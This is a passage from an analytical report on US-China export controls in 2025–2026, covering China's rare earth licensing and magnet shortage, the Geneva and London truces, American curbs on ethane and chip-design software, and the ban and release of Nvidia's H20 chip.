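Almost all of that money buys metals for permanent magnets, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* explains. The dominant type combines neodymium with iron and boron, and small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep it working at high temperatures. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, robots and drones. An electric car's motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnet. Even 2 kilograms of pure neodymium and praseodymium oxide, the main rare earth ingredients,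 would have cost less than $140 at 2025 prices, but a carmaker without the magnet cannot finish the car. A $3.5 billion market can therefore produce a large R, the value of the relief a rival can offer. The relief is worth as much as the stalled production, which can be hundreds of times the price of the metal.

China's share of rare earth production is larger at each later stage of the supply chain. In 2024 it mined 61 percent of the world's rare earths and refined 91 percent of the key ones, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Keen and Georges (2026). The Center on Global Energy Policy puts China's share of the main type of rare earth magnet at 94 percent. A new mine in another country therefore does little to reduce reliance on China if the ore still has to be processed there.

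The United States also depends on China for metals that aren't used in magnets. It imports all its yttrium, which protects jet engines from extreme heat. Many American companies also kept very small stocks of rare earths to free up cash, while some Japanese companies held over a year's supply, according to *China suspends rare earth, magnet exports*.

Replacing Chinese rare earths takes years, mostly because of cost. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told Keen and Georges that refined compounds from Western producers cost five to six times as much as Chinese ones. An analyst they interviewed expected no notable new capacity for the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, before 2027. Mak argues that China's hold on rare earths is still easier to break than the American-led hold on advanced chips, because other countries already know how to process the metals. If she is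 right, China can use rare earths as leverage only for a limited time.

### From licences to an embargo

In 2020 China adopted an Export Control Law, which CSIS describes as modelled heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled goods and restricted organisations. It used the law after the first American chip controls. According to The Asia Group's *Industry Risks and Responses to China's Export Controls on Critical Minerals* (2026), in July 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment, citing national security. It added graphite the same year. The licences gave Chinese officials the same discretion as BIS to allow or block trade.

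China went much further in December 2024, a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory were announced. It banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States. It also tightened its checks on graphite and barred exports of any dual-use goods to American military users. JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* records that when China suspended the mineral ban in November 2025, it kept the prohibition on military users. China's system therefore also mixes leverage with denial, since Beijing was willing to suspend the ban on the metals but not to supply the American armed forces.

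### April 2025: licensing seven rare earths

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep new tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which took effect the same day, covers the metals, their alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium.

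On paper this was a denial control. The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation, applies to every destination, and contains no demand. The metals also have well-known military uses. But the timing suggests leverage, since no new military threat had appeared in those two days. Reuters also reported the licensing as retaliation for the tariffs. BIS had justified its own chip rules in much the same language, so Beijing could say it was only doing what Washington did.

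China required export licences before it was ready to issue them. It had "barely started" to set up a process, according to a New York Times report summarised in the National Association of Manufacturers' *China Suspends Critical Minerals Exports*. Customs officers also held shipments of magnets that needed no licence while they asked for proof of what was inside, because controlled and uncontrolled magnets share a customs code, according to SMM (2025), a Chinese metals information service. Separately, China cut off 16 named American companies and later extended the list to 28.

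The table shows China's exports of rare earth magnets to all countries. The March and April figures come from SMM's *China's Rare Earth Permanent Magnet Material Imports and Exports* (2025), and the May and June figures come from Lv and Howe's *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (2025).

| Month in 2025 | Tonnes | Change on previous month | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,325 | | |
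| April | 2,627 | −51% | Licensing begins on 4 April |
| May | 1,238 | −53% | Geneva truce, then new American curbs |
| June | 3,188 | +158% | London talks |

Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell further than those to other buyers. The United States received only 46 tonnes in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025), down from about 585 tonnes in March. The March figure is calculated from Reuters' *China’s rare earth magnet exports fall 1.6% in March* (2026), a report on the following year's data. American imports in May were therefore about 8 percent of their March level, compared with about 25 percent for all other buyers. Slow licensing would explain a general fall, but the steeper fall for American buyers points to deliberate pressure, unless they happened to order more of the controlled types.

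The shortage disrupted factories within two months. Lv and Howe reported that some carmakers outside China partly halted production. Several European car-parts plants stopped in early June, and European chip companies warned that they were weeks from doing the same, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). The licence requirement applied to European orders too, although Europe had not imposed the American tariffs.

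Customs data don't support CSIS's claim that China stopped rare earth exports "entirely" in mid-May. China continued to export magnets in small quantities, and its other rare earth exports rose 23 percent in May to their highest level in a year, because most of that trade was in metals that needed no licence. China had restricted a narrow set of products that were hard to replace and kept earning money from the rest.

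### Geneva, and what each side thought it had been promised

By early May, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. Negotiators agreed to a truce in Geneva and published it on 12 May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side removed its latest tariff increases and suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days, which lowered the American rate to 30 percent.

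China also promised to suspend or remove "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States since April 2, 2025". The statement does not mention rare earths. The promise plainly covered China's cut-off of the 28 American companies, and Beijing suspended it for 90 days so that exporters could apply for licences to supply them (The Deep Dive, *China Lifts Rare Earth Curbs on US Firms After Tariff Breakthrough*, 2025). China kept the licence requirement itself, which applied worldwide and so, read literally, was not a measure "against the United States". American officials had expected much more. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, said that Washington wanted magnets to flow as they had before April, and that shipments had risen by less than the two sides had agreed (Lee, *US seeks deal in London on China rare earth flows, Hassett says*, 2025).

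China also had a grievance over the warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips that the Commerce Department issued on 13 May, the day it rescinded the diffusion rule. The department argued that Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in violation of American export controls. American rules forbid companies to deal in goods they know to be connected with a violation, so anyone who used an Ascend chip risked a penalty. In its press release, BIS at first called such use a violation "anywhere in the world". It soon deleted this phrase but kept the guidance.

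China's commerce ministry said the guidance seriously violated the Geneva consensus and that the softer wording changed nothing, according to Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). On 21 May the ministry warned that companies following the guidance might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions (Export Compliance Daily, *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*, 2025). A company that used Huawei's chips could now get into trouble with the US for ignoring the guidance or with China for following it.

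The Geneva statement contains no American promise about export controls, which were not up for negotiation there, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. Each government was therefore accusing the other of breaking a promise that the text did not clearly contain. It is hard to say how much of the May shortage was a response to the guidance, because the monthly figures combine the weeks before and after it, and the licensing backlog was real.

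### American curbs designed to be lifted

Washington responded in late May by creating bargaining chips of its own. BIS used is-informed letters to impose them quickly.

The Commerce Department told Cadence on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. Siemens of Germany received similar restrictions. Together the three companies held over 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). The department also suspended sales of jet engines and parts to COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer of the C919 airliner.

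On 23 May BIS required Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company, to obtain a licence to export ethane, and on 3 June it announced that it intended to deny licences for three cargoes totalling about 2.2 million barrels (Enterprise Products Partners' *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses to Export* (2025)). BIS told exporters there was an "unacceptable risk" of military use. The requirement also covered butane at first, but BIS soon dropped that part.

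The ethane curb hurt both countries. China had bought 47 percent of American ethane exports in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA (2025)). By mid-June, seven very large ethane carriers, nearly a quarter of the world's fleet of such ships, were stalled off the Gulf Coast. The EIA reported that Chinese plants that can run only on ethane had shut down because they had no other source of imports. American producers had more ethane than the domestic market could absorb.

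That mutual damage weakened the curb as a threat, because Beijing could see that American companies would press to end it whether or not China conceded. *US ethane exports slump as China flows blocked* (Strahan, 2025) reported that traders already expected the dispute to be short.

American officials were fairly open about the purpose of the curbs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television on 11 June that China had "pulled out their card" of rare earth magnets and that the United States had "put in ours". People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Washington would lift at least some of the restrictions if China approved all the mineral licences for American companies, according to Transport Topics. The government was therefore willing to ease the curbs in return for minerals, without any change in the risk that had supposedly justified them.

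The chip-design software is the more revealing case because it has strategic value. Chinese companies need it to design the AI processors that the 2022 rules were supposed to keep from them. A government that cared only about denying China this technology would have had a reason to keep the restriction. BIS lifted it after 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. This only restored sales that the United States had allowed until May, but CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to Chinese makers of design software after the cut-off, and that the sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. A brief control imposed for leverage can therefore speed up a rival's search for substitutes without denying it much.

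### London: who lifted what

Trump and Xi spoke by phone in early June, and talks opened in London on 9 June. The two sides signed a framework later that month. China's commerce ministry said it would review and approve eligible export applications "in accordance with the law", and that the United States would in turn lift a series of restrictions (Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025), in *Bessent says new U.S.-China deal is a sign of ‘de-escalation’*). Washington also agreed to stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas. Lv and Howe reported that the agreement included the planned return of Nvidia's H20, but officials later gave conflicting accounts of whether it did.

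The United States lifted the ethane curb in stages. In the last week of June BIS allowed companies to load ethane and sail to Chinese ports, but not to unload it (Bloomberg Government's *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (2025)). It removed the last condition on 2 July, after the two sides had settled their remaining differences over magnet shipments, with at least eight ships already on their way (Somasekhar and Freifeld (2025), in *US paves way to resume ethane exports to China amid trade truce*). This was a practical way to provide assurance, because China could see from the tankers at sea that relief was coming, and Washington could still withhold the cargo if the magnets failed to arrive.

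By early July the main measures stood as follows. The dates for the software letters come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The date for the engines comes from Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025).

| Measure | Imposed | Status in early July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US: chip-design software | 23 and 29 May | Lifted 2 July |
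| US: ethane | 23 May | Lifted 2 July |
| US: jet engines for COMAC | Late May | Lifted 3 July |
| China: cut-off of 28 American companies | April | Suspended for 90 days in May |
| China: licences for seven rare earths | 4 April | In force |
| China: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | December 2024 | In force |

The exchange was lopsided because the United States withdrew its measures, while China kept its rule and promised to process applications under it. Kurtenbach and Weissert noted that Beijing could still speed up or slow down approvals. On 22 July, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to the head of BIS to ask how he would ensure that China honoured the Geneva and London agreements. By then the US government had lifted the curbs it had imposed for that purpose, though it could have reimposed them in a day by sending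 new letters.

Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes in June, 60 percent of the March level, and to 619 tonnes in July, slightly above it. Shipments to all other countries had also recovered to 60 percent of their March level in June, so American buyers stopped faring worse than others around the time of the talks. The American curbs on ethane and software most likely helped the United States regain equal treatment, but they cannot explain the whole increase, because shipments also recovered to countries that had not threatened China's supply of either.

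### Does China gain most from short restrictions?

*The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025), a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, offers an explanation for why China eased off so quickly. It models a two-player game in which China chooses whether to restrict exports, and the rest of the world chooses whether to invest in its own supply or keep depending on China.

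If China restricts exports and the others wait, prices rise, and China may earn more from selling less because buyers have few substitutes. If the others invest instead, China permanently loses part of its market. If they invest while China is still exporting, they pay for plants that may not be able to compete with Chinese prices. The brief concludes that in a single round the only stable outcome is the status quo, in which China exports and nobody else invests.

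That conclusion depends on the order of moves. Under the brief's assumption about prices, China would do better to restrict exports if the rest of the world were certain to wait rather than invest. The status quo is stable only if China expects other countries to respond by investing in new plants. They do respond, but slowly, so China can restrict exports, win a concession, and resume sales before the new plants make financial sense.

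A rough calculation shows how this works. Suppose a producer outside China needs $110 a kilogram to cover its costs, the normal price is $60, and the price during a restriction is $200. If restrictions are in force for a share s of the plant's life, its average price is

60 + 140s.

The plant breaks even only if s is at least 50 ÷ 140, or about 36 percent. An embargo lasting most of a decade would make the plant a good investment. If China restricts exports for three months every two years, s is 12.5 percent and the average price is only $77.50, so a private investor would not build it.

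The $200 is invented, but the other figures roughly follow a real contract. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years, about $50 above the market price. The guarantee removes s from the investor's calculation, so China can no longer deter the investment by resuming exports. The American government pays the difference while prices stay low.

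The spring of 2025 fits the argument for short restrictions fairly well. The severe shortage lasted about two months, China got the American curbs removed, and its sales recovered. It exported 62,585 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, the most since at least 2014, according to Mining Weekly's *China's 2025 rare earth exports hit highest since at least 2014* (2026). The pattern returned in October, when China announced much wider controls and then suspended them under a truce. In November 2026, Fitzgerald reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) that China had extended that suspension by only two months.

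The brief is less accurate when it calls the April policy a "rapid reversal". Only the shortage was temporary, as the brief acknowledges elsewhere, and the licence requirement was still in force in January 2026. A permanent rule that officials can apply strictly or loosely suits this strategy better than a series of bans, because they can restrict exports again without an announcement.

Supplies to the United States did not permanently return to normal either. The Center on Global Energy Policy found that magnet shipments there fell 22 percent in the year to April 2026 from the year before. In August 2026 they were 512 tonnes, 13 percent below the previous August, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Yet China's total magnet exports set a record in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026).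 A model that treats the rest of the world as one player cannot produce this result. China can restrict one customer for a long time while supplying the others, who then have less reason to pay for alternatives.

The brief does warn that repeated restrictions may lead countries to invest whatever the cost, and the MP Materials contract is an example. Beijing has since responded in a way that the model leaves out. In June 2026, according to S&P Global, it barred exports of dual-use goods to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, an American magnet maker. Both companies are trying to build the supply chain that would weaken China's threat, and they now have to do so without controlled Chinese materials.

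## Why did Washington ban the H20 and then release it?

The H20 ban is harder to interpret than the curbs on ethane and chip-design software. Officials discussed it for months before the tariff fight of April 2025 and defended it as a security measure through June. They dropped it in July, giving several explanations that were hard to reconcile.

### A ban months in preparation

In January 2025 Arab News reported that Trump officials had begun early discussions of limits on the H20, an idea that dated from the Biden administration. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just surprised the American industry with a powerful AI model. On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China, wrote to the national security adviser. They said DeepSeek had used the H20 extensively and asked the administration to consider the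 security benefits of controlling the chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for a control.

The new restriction was ready by early April. On 4 April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had put the restriction on hold. One of their sources said the White House did this after Nvidia promised new investments in American AI data centres.

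Their story appeared on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Either the sources were wrong or the pause lasted less than a week.

Nvidia (2025) told investors in a filing that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

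The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory or the links between chips, and Nvidia had built the H20 around that gap. The new requirement targeted both features. It also had a basis in older rules, because BIS had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld report that the Institute for Progress argued that the Chinese company Tencent had very likely already broken those rules by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

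Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy, but it booked $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter to 27 April it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Chinese companies had expected the ban, and Feng and Allyn cite a report that they bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Most of that must have been orders rather than deliveries, given Nvidia's own sales figures.

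### June: "no quid pro quo"

On 9 June, as the London talks opened, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would ease some controls once China promised to release rare earths. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) quotes him excluding the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", which the publication took to include the H20. He said lifting those controls "would be a new thing".

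Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just led the American side at the London talks, told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*. Asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, he said it had done the opposite, citing the H20 ban. He called the H20 "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip".

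The next day Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, whether he had approved any controls to strengthen the administration's hand in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said BIS based its controls on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests".

### July: four explanations in a day

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licences. Three senior officials explained the decision the next day.

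Bessent said the government would grant licences if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. Asked why the administration had changed its mind, he called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked again whether there was a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic", in which each side had things the other wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, agreed that the release was part of the trade negotiation, but called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip", meaning outdated. Both men's remarks are in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*.

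Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters of the renewed H20 sales, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to The Star's *Nvidia’s resumption of AI chips to China* (2025). On television he gave another reason, saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Quartz, *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*).

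These statements, together with Huang's visit, suggest four possible explanations, and each leads one to expect something different at each stage.

| Explanation | Before the ban | During the talks | At the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban was planned as leverage | Little security review, and a start date that follows the trade dispute | Officials offer to lift it | China gives something in return |
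| Rare-earth pressure broke a security ban | Security worries that predate the dispute | Officials refuse to trade it until the shortage hurts | The threat is unchanged, and magnets flow |
| Nvidia lobbied for the reversal | No particular pattern | Huang seeks access to the president | The decision follows a meeting and surprises the agencies |
| Officials came to prefer a dependent China | Officials believe in denial | Some of them argue for selling | The release makes sense without any Chinese concession, and stronger chips follow |

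### Was the ban planned as leverage?

The timing and form of the ban give this explanation some support. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the letter to Nvidia went out on the day Washington raised its tariffs on China to 125 percent. That was also five days after Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. BIS also used an is-informed letter, which is easy to withdraw.

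The letter itself is not strong evidence that Washington wanted to keep its options open, because the Biden administration started the same way. According to The Wire China, it privately told Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences, and published the full rule that October. The H20 case is unusual because no rule followed. Rhodium Group was still waiting for one after the release in July, more than three months after the letter. The government may have been keeping its options open, or it may have had too few people to write the rule. BIS lost senior staff in February, and Feng and Allyn's sources already blamed a lack of staff for delays to the H20 restrictions.

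The trade fight does not easily explain the months of preparation before the ban. Officials and lawmakers from both parties were worried about the H20 in January and February, before the April tariffs and before China restricted the seven metals. They gave specific reasons, and the letter addressed them. The trade fight may well explain why the White House approved the restriction on 9 April after reportedly shelving it, since the clash with Beijing left little reason to hold back. But that would explain only the timing of the ban, because security officials had already supplied its content.

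Washington made no public demand of China when it banned the H20. The government told Nvidia that the ban would last indefinitely, then cited it to the Senate as proof of toughness. Bessent's claim about Geneva conflicts with Bloomberg's reporting, reprinted in Transport Topics, that export controls were not under negotiation there. According to the same report, the London talks also excluded Nvidia's high-end chips, and the planned rollback covered only curbs from the previous month, which would leave out the April ban on the H20.

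Negotiators may have said something different in private. Lutnick said of the Chinese in the magnets deal that "we told them that we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). If they did, the June statements were misleading. But an offer made in June is weak evidence of why the government imposed the ban in April. Rhodium Group understood officials to be claiming in July that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along, and noted that they had never said so before. Bessent himself said only that Washington used the ban in the talks, which a government can do with a control it originally meant to keep.

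The ban probably began as a sincere attempt to keep the H20 out of China. Minutes from the Geneva and London trade talks could show when it became a bargaining chip, and an internal security assessment from before 9 April would nearly settle the question of its original purpose.

### Rare earths or Jensen Huang?

The magnet shortage gave Washington a strong reason to make concessions, and chips were an obvious candidate. According to The Japan Times, relaxing the controls on AI chips had been one of China's biggest requests to American officials for years, although Chinese officials denied asking for the H20 in particular. Discussing the reversal at the end of July, researcher Sam Winter-Levy said he thought fear of renewed rare earth restrictions was making the administration reluctant to take tough measures of any kind (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

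The dates don't fit a simple swap of the H20 for magnets very well. Magnet shipments had already partly recovered in June, and Washington lifted its curbs on software and ethane on 2 July. If the H20 was part of the same deal, Washington released it almost two weeks after making its other concessions. It might have done so because China could still slow export approvals again, and Washington wanted to prevent another shortage as well as end the last one. Beijing also had other things to offer. Rhodium Group points out that just before the H20 announcement, China's competition regulator approved the American software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, another American firm.

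Bessent wanted to move on to wider talks with China, which Rhodium Group expected to lead towards a meeting between Trump and Xi. Washington could therefore have released the H20 as a gesture of goodwill, without securing anything specific in return. The release would still have been a result of Chinese pressure.

The case for lobbying rests mainly on Trump's hour-long meeting with Huang on 10 July. The New York Times reported that Trump had decided to lift the ban by the end of it. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's account. If American negotiators had already promised China the H20 in the magnets deal, which the two sides settled in June, Huang was asking for something the US had already agreed to. If Trump decided only on 10 July, the June promise was at most tentative. A dated record of the negotiations or the meeting would distinguish the two explanations better than anything officials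 have said since.

Huang had worked hard to get the meeting. After the ban he travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted sympathetic White House officials, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. In August Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded distinctly like Nvidia's private talking points. Razdan reported that the terms by then included a share of the revenue for the government, and that Trump said he had personally negotiated them with Huang.

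But lobbying had failed before. The dinner on 4 April delayed the ban by a few days at best. On 14 April Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States, and the government told it the same day that the ban was indefinite. Huang was also urging Washington to reverse its chip curbs around the time of the London talks, when officials were still ruling that out. He had access and money to offer in April too, so neither can fully explain the reversal in July.

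The release may have required both rare earth pressure and lobbying. In the earlier inequality, R > D + c, suppose the penalty c is 0, the value of denial D is 6 and the relief R is 5, so the control survives. If Nvidia then persuades the president that denying China the H20 is worth only 4, D falls to 4 and the same relief is enough, although China has offered nothing new. This would explain why Huang's lobbying failed in April, when little relief was available, and why the shortage alone did not produce the release in June.

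A company also had to persuade only a few people. The White House had closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had helped design the Biden controls. The Wire China's sources said that BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences, and that Kessler had limited access to Lutnick. One former State Department official said that a few people in the White House and the Commerce Department were increasingly making the decisions on AI. As a result, the president might hear a company's good argument without hearing a contrary assessment from the agencies.

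### The argument for keeping China dependent

Some Chinese leaders reportedly found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, but there was a serious argument behind it, which was essentially Huang's. Nvidia's chips work with CUDA, the company's own software tools, which most AI developers already know. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have to learn Huawei's tools instead, and their orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Huawei can then sell its chips and software together abroad. Bessent called this a "digital Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure in other countries. Sacks said that selling the H20 would let the United States deprive Huawei of market share, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

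The resulting policy is to sell China chips slightly better than those it can make, while keeping the best for American and allied customers. Rhodium Group calls this a return to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. The new scale is slightly different because Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build", so his limits would rise with China's progress rather than America's.

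Moolenaar, one of the release's main critics, accepted much of this. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reported that he agreed with the basic premise that H20 sales would spread American technology and earn money for American research, but thought it more important to keep American components out of China's military. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he set out his objections and asked for a "floating technical benchmark" set slightly above current Chinese chips, which is close to Lutnick's own rule. They disagreed about what China could already make.

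Bessent's defence of the release also depends on whether Huawei had an equivalent chip. If it did, denying China the H20 achieved little, and Washington could allow sales with little loss or trade them for something useful. Moolenaar replied that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could produce, particularly in memory. Both arguments had some basis, because a Chinese chip could match the H20's reduced arithmetic speed and still be much worse at running models.

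Bessent's case depends on the quantity of Chinese chips as well as their quality. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Rhodium Group cites outside estimates of 700,000 or more, which include chips built around parts that Huawei obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. Divyansh Kaushik, of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that a million H20s could significantly narrow the American lead in AI.

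This example assumes, in Bessent's favour, that a Huawei chip is exactly as good as an H20. It also assumes that Chinese buyers want 1.2 million chips a year, prefer Nvidia's, and can buy a million from Nvidia. The demand figure is invented, but the example shows how much depends on Huawei's capacity.

| Huawei can make | China's supply without the H20 | China's supply with it | Sales Huawei loses |
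|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 million | None |
| 700,000 | 700,000 | 1.2 million | 500,000 |
| 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1 million |

In the bottom row, the case for selling is strong, because China gains no computing power and Huawei loses most of its customers. In the top row, the sale multiplies China's supply by six and takes nothing from Huawei, which still sells every chip it can make. The administration's June estimate matched the top row. Part of the argument still holds, because developers who get H20s will keep writing software for Nvidia's tools whichever row is right, and Huawei may have to lower its prices. But the claim that the H20 would cut off Huawei's revenue is true only if Huawei has chips to spare.

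Officials had not agreed on whether China could make enough advanced chips. The Wire China reports that Lutnick told lawmakers in June that China would make only around 200,000, far fewer than it needed. But in July he said that China was "more than capable of building their own". Sacks attacked the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

Another difficulty, according to Rhodium Group, is that relaxing the limits whenever Chinese chips improve would give Beijing an extra reason to subsidise them, because each advance would also win access to better American chips. Chinese buyers would take the H20s but keep investing in Huawei, because Washington had already cut them off once. Huawei was reportedly working on software to run programs written for CUDA on its own chips, which would make it easier for buyers to leave Nvidia later.

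Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan who left the government in August, told The Wire China that China's armed forces would get the AI they wanted whether or not Nvidia sold the H20, and that the controls were really about economic competition. He may be right about the armed forces, which need far fewer chips than a whole economy does. If so, the ban's value lay mostly in slowing the spread of AI through Chinese business. But a million extra chips for running models would then matter more, because Chinese businesses would use them to adopt AI.

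It is unclear whether this argument caused the release or officials adopted it afterwards. There is little sign that it was official policy towards China before July. When Sacks campaigned against the diffusion rule in May, he defended sales to the rest of the world and called for "aggressive steps" against the diversion of chips to China. Bessent was still citing the ban with pride on 11 June. But Winter-Levy believed that some officials had genuinely been convinced, and the argument persisted after the deal, which it probably would not have done if it had been invented only to excuse one awkward bargain. Trump said in August that he might allow a weakened version of a much newer Nvidia chip, and in December, with Sacks's support, he said he would allow the H200. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that Sacks was soon questioning whether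 China would buy it.

The dependence argument is also hard to reconcile with the trade deal. If selling the H20 weakens Huawei, the sale benefits the United States and isn't a concession. A negotiator can still get something in return for a step they would have taken anyway, but only while the other side doesn't know that. Lutnick described the release as both part of the magnets deal and a way to keep China dependent, which told Beijing that Washington already wanted to make the sale it had offered in trade.

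### Can both official accounts be true?

In a letter to Lutnick dated 27 July, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks recalled that the administration had justified the ban in April by the harm the chips could do to national security (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They argued that if Huawei really had an equivalent chip, the administration either had misled Congress about its purpose in April or was misleading it now. They also said the July statements contradicted Kessler's testimony.

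Their dilemma does not cover every possibility. Huawei could have caught up between April and July, but Kessler's estimate in the middle of that period makes this unlikely, and Moolenaar asked the department in his letter to explain what had changed. The government could also have imposed the ban for security reasons and traded it away later. In that case, the April justification was honest, and so was Kessler's denial that he had approved the H20 ban for leverage. The doubtful statement would be the one about an equivalent chip, because it made a concession look like a technical judgement.

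Kessler's denial is much harder to reconcile with the curbs on ethane and chip-design software. He made it one day after Lutnick described those curbs on television as a response to China's restrictions on magnet exports. The Wire China reports that officials drafted the software controls without BIS staff, so Kessler may not have considered them his agency's work. His phrase about foreign policy interests could also allow for using controls as leverage.

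Bessent's statements are harder to reconcile. On 11 June, just after the London talks, he told senators that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. A month later he said he had used the H20 in those talks. The two statements would be compatible if he raised the chip in London without reaching a deal on it and the two sides added it to the bargain afterwards, but no official has described events that way.

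One Trump official gave The Wire China a simpler defence, that the H20 needed no licence before April and still needed one after July. This is accurate, since Washington had agreed to approve sales but had not withdrawn the requirement. By late August BIS had licensed the chip for some Chinese customers. Washington could now decide how many H20s China received and change its mind without announcing it, much as Beijing could with magnets. The pattern of approvals would be better evidence of Washington's purpose than the statements of 15 July. Approvals should rise and fall with magnet shipments if Washington was mainly using the chip as leverage, or follow Huawei's output if it was trying to hold back Huawei.

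## Could the law have stopped the controls from being traded or sold?

The Trump administration banned H20 exports to China by letter and later allowed them by approving licences, and Congress voted on neither step. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, but Congress has broadly delegated its control over exports to the executive branch, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* explains. From August 2025 the administration also asked chipmakers to pay for access to China. American law did almost nothing to stop the administration from allowing the exports, but the payments faced two prohibitions, one in ECRA and one in the Constitution.

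### What the executive can do alone

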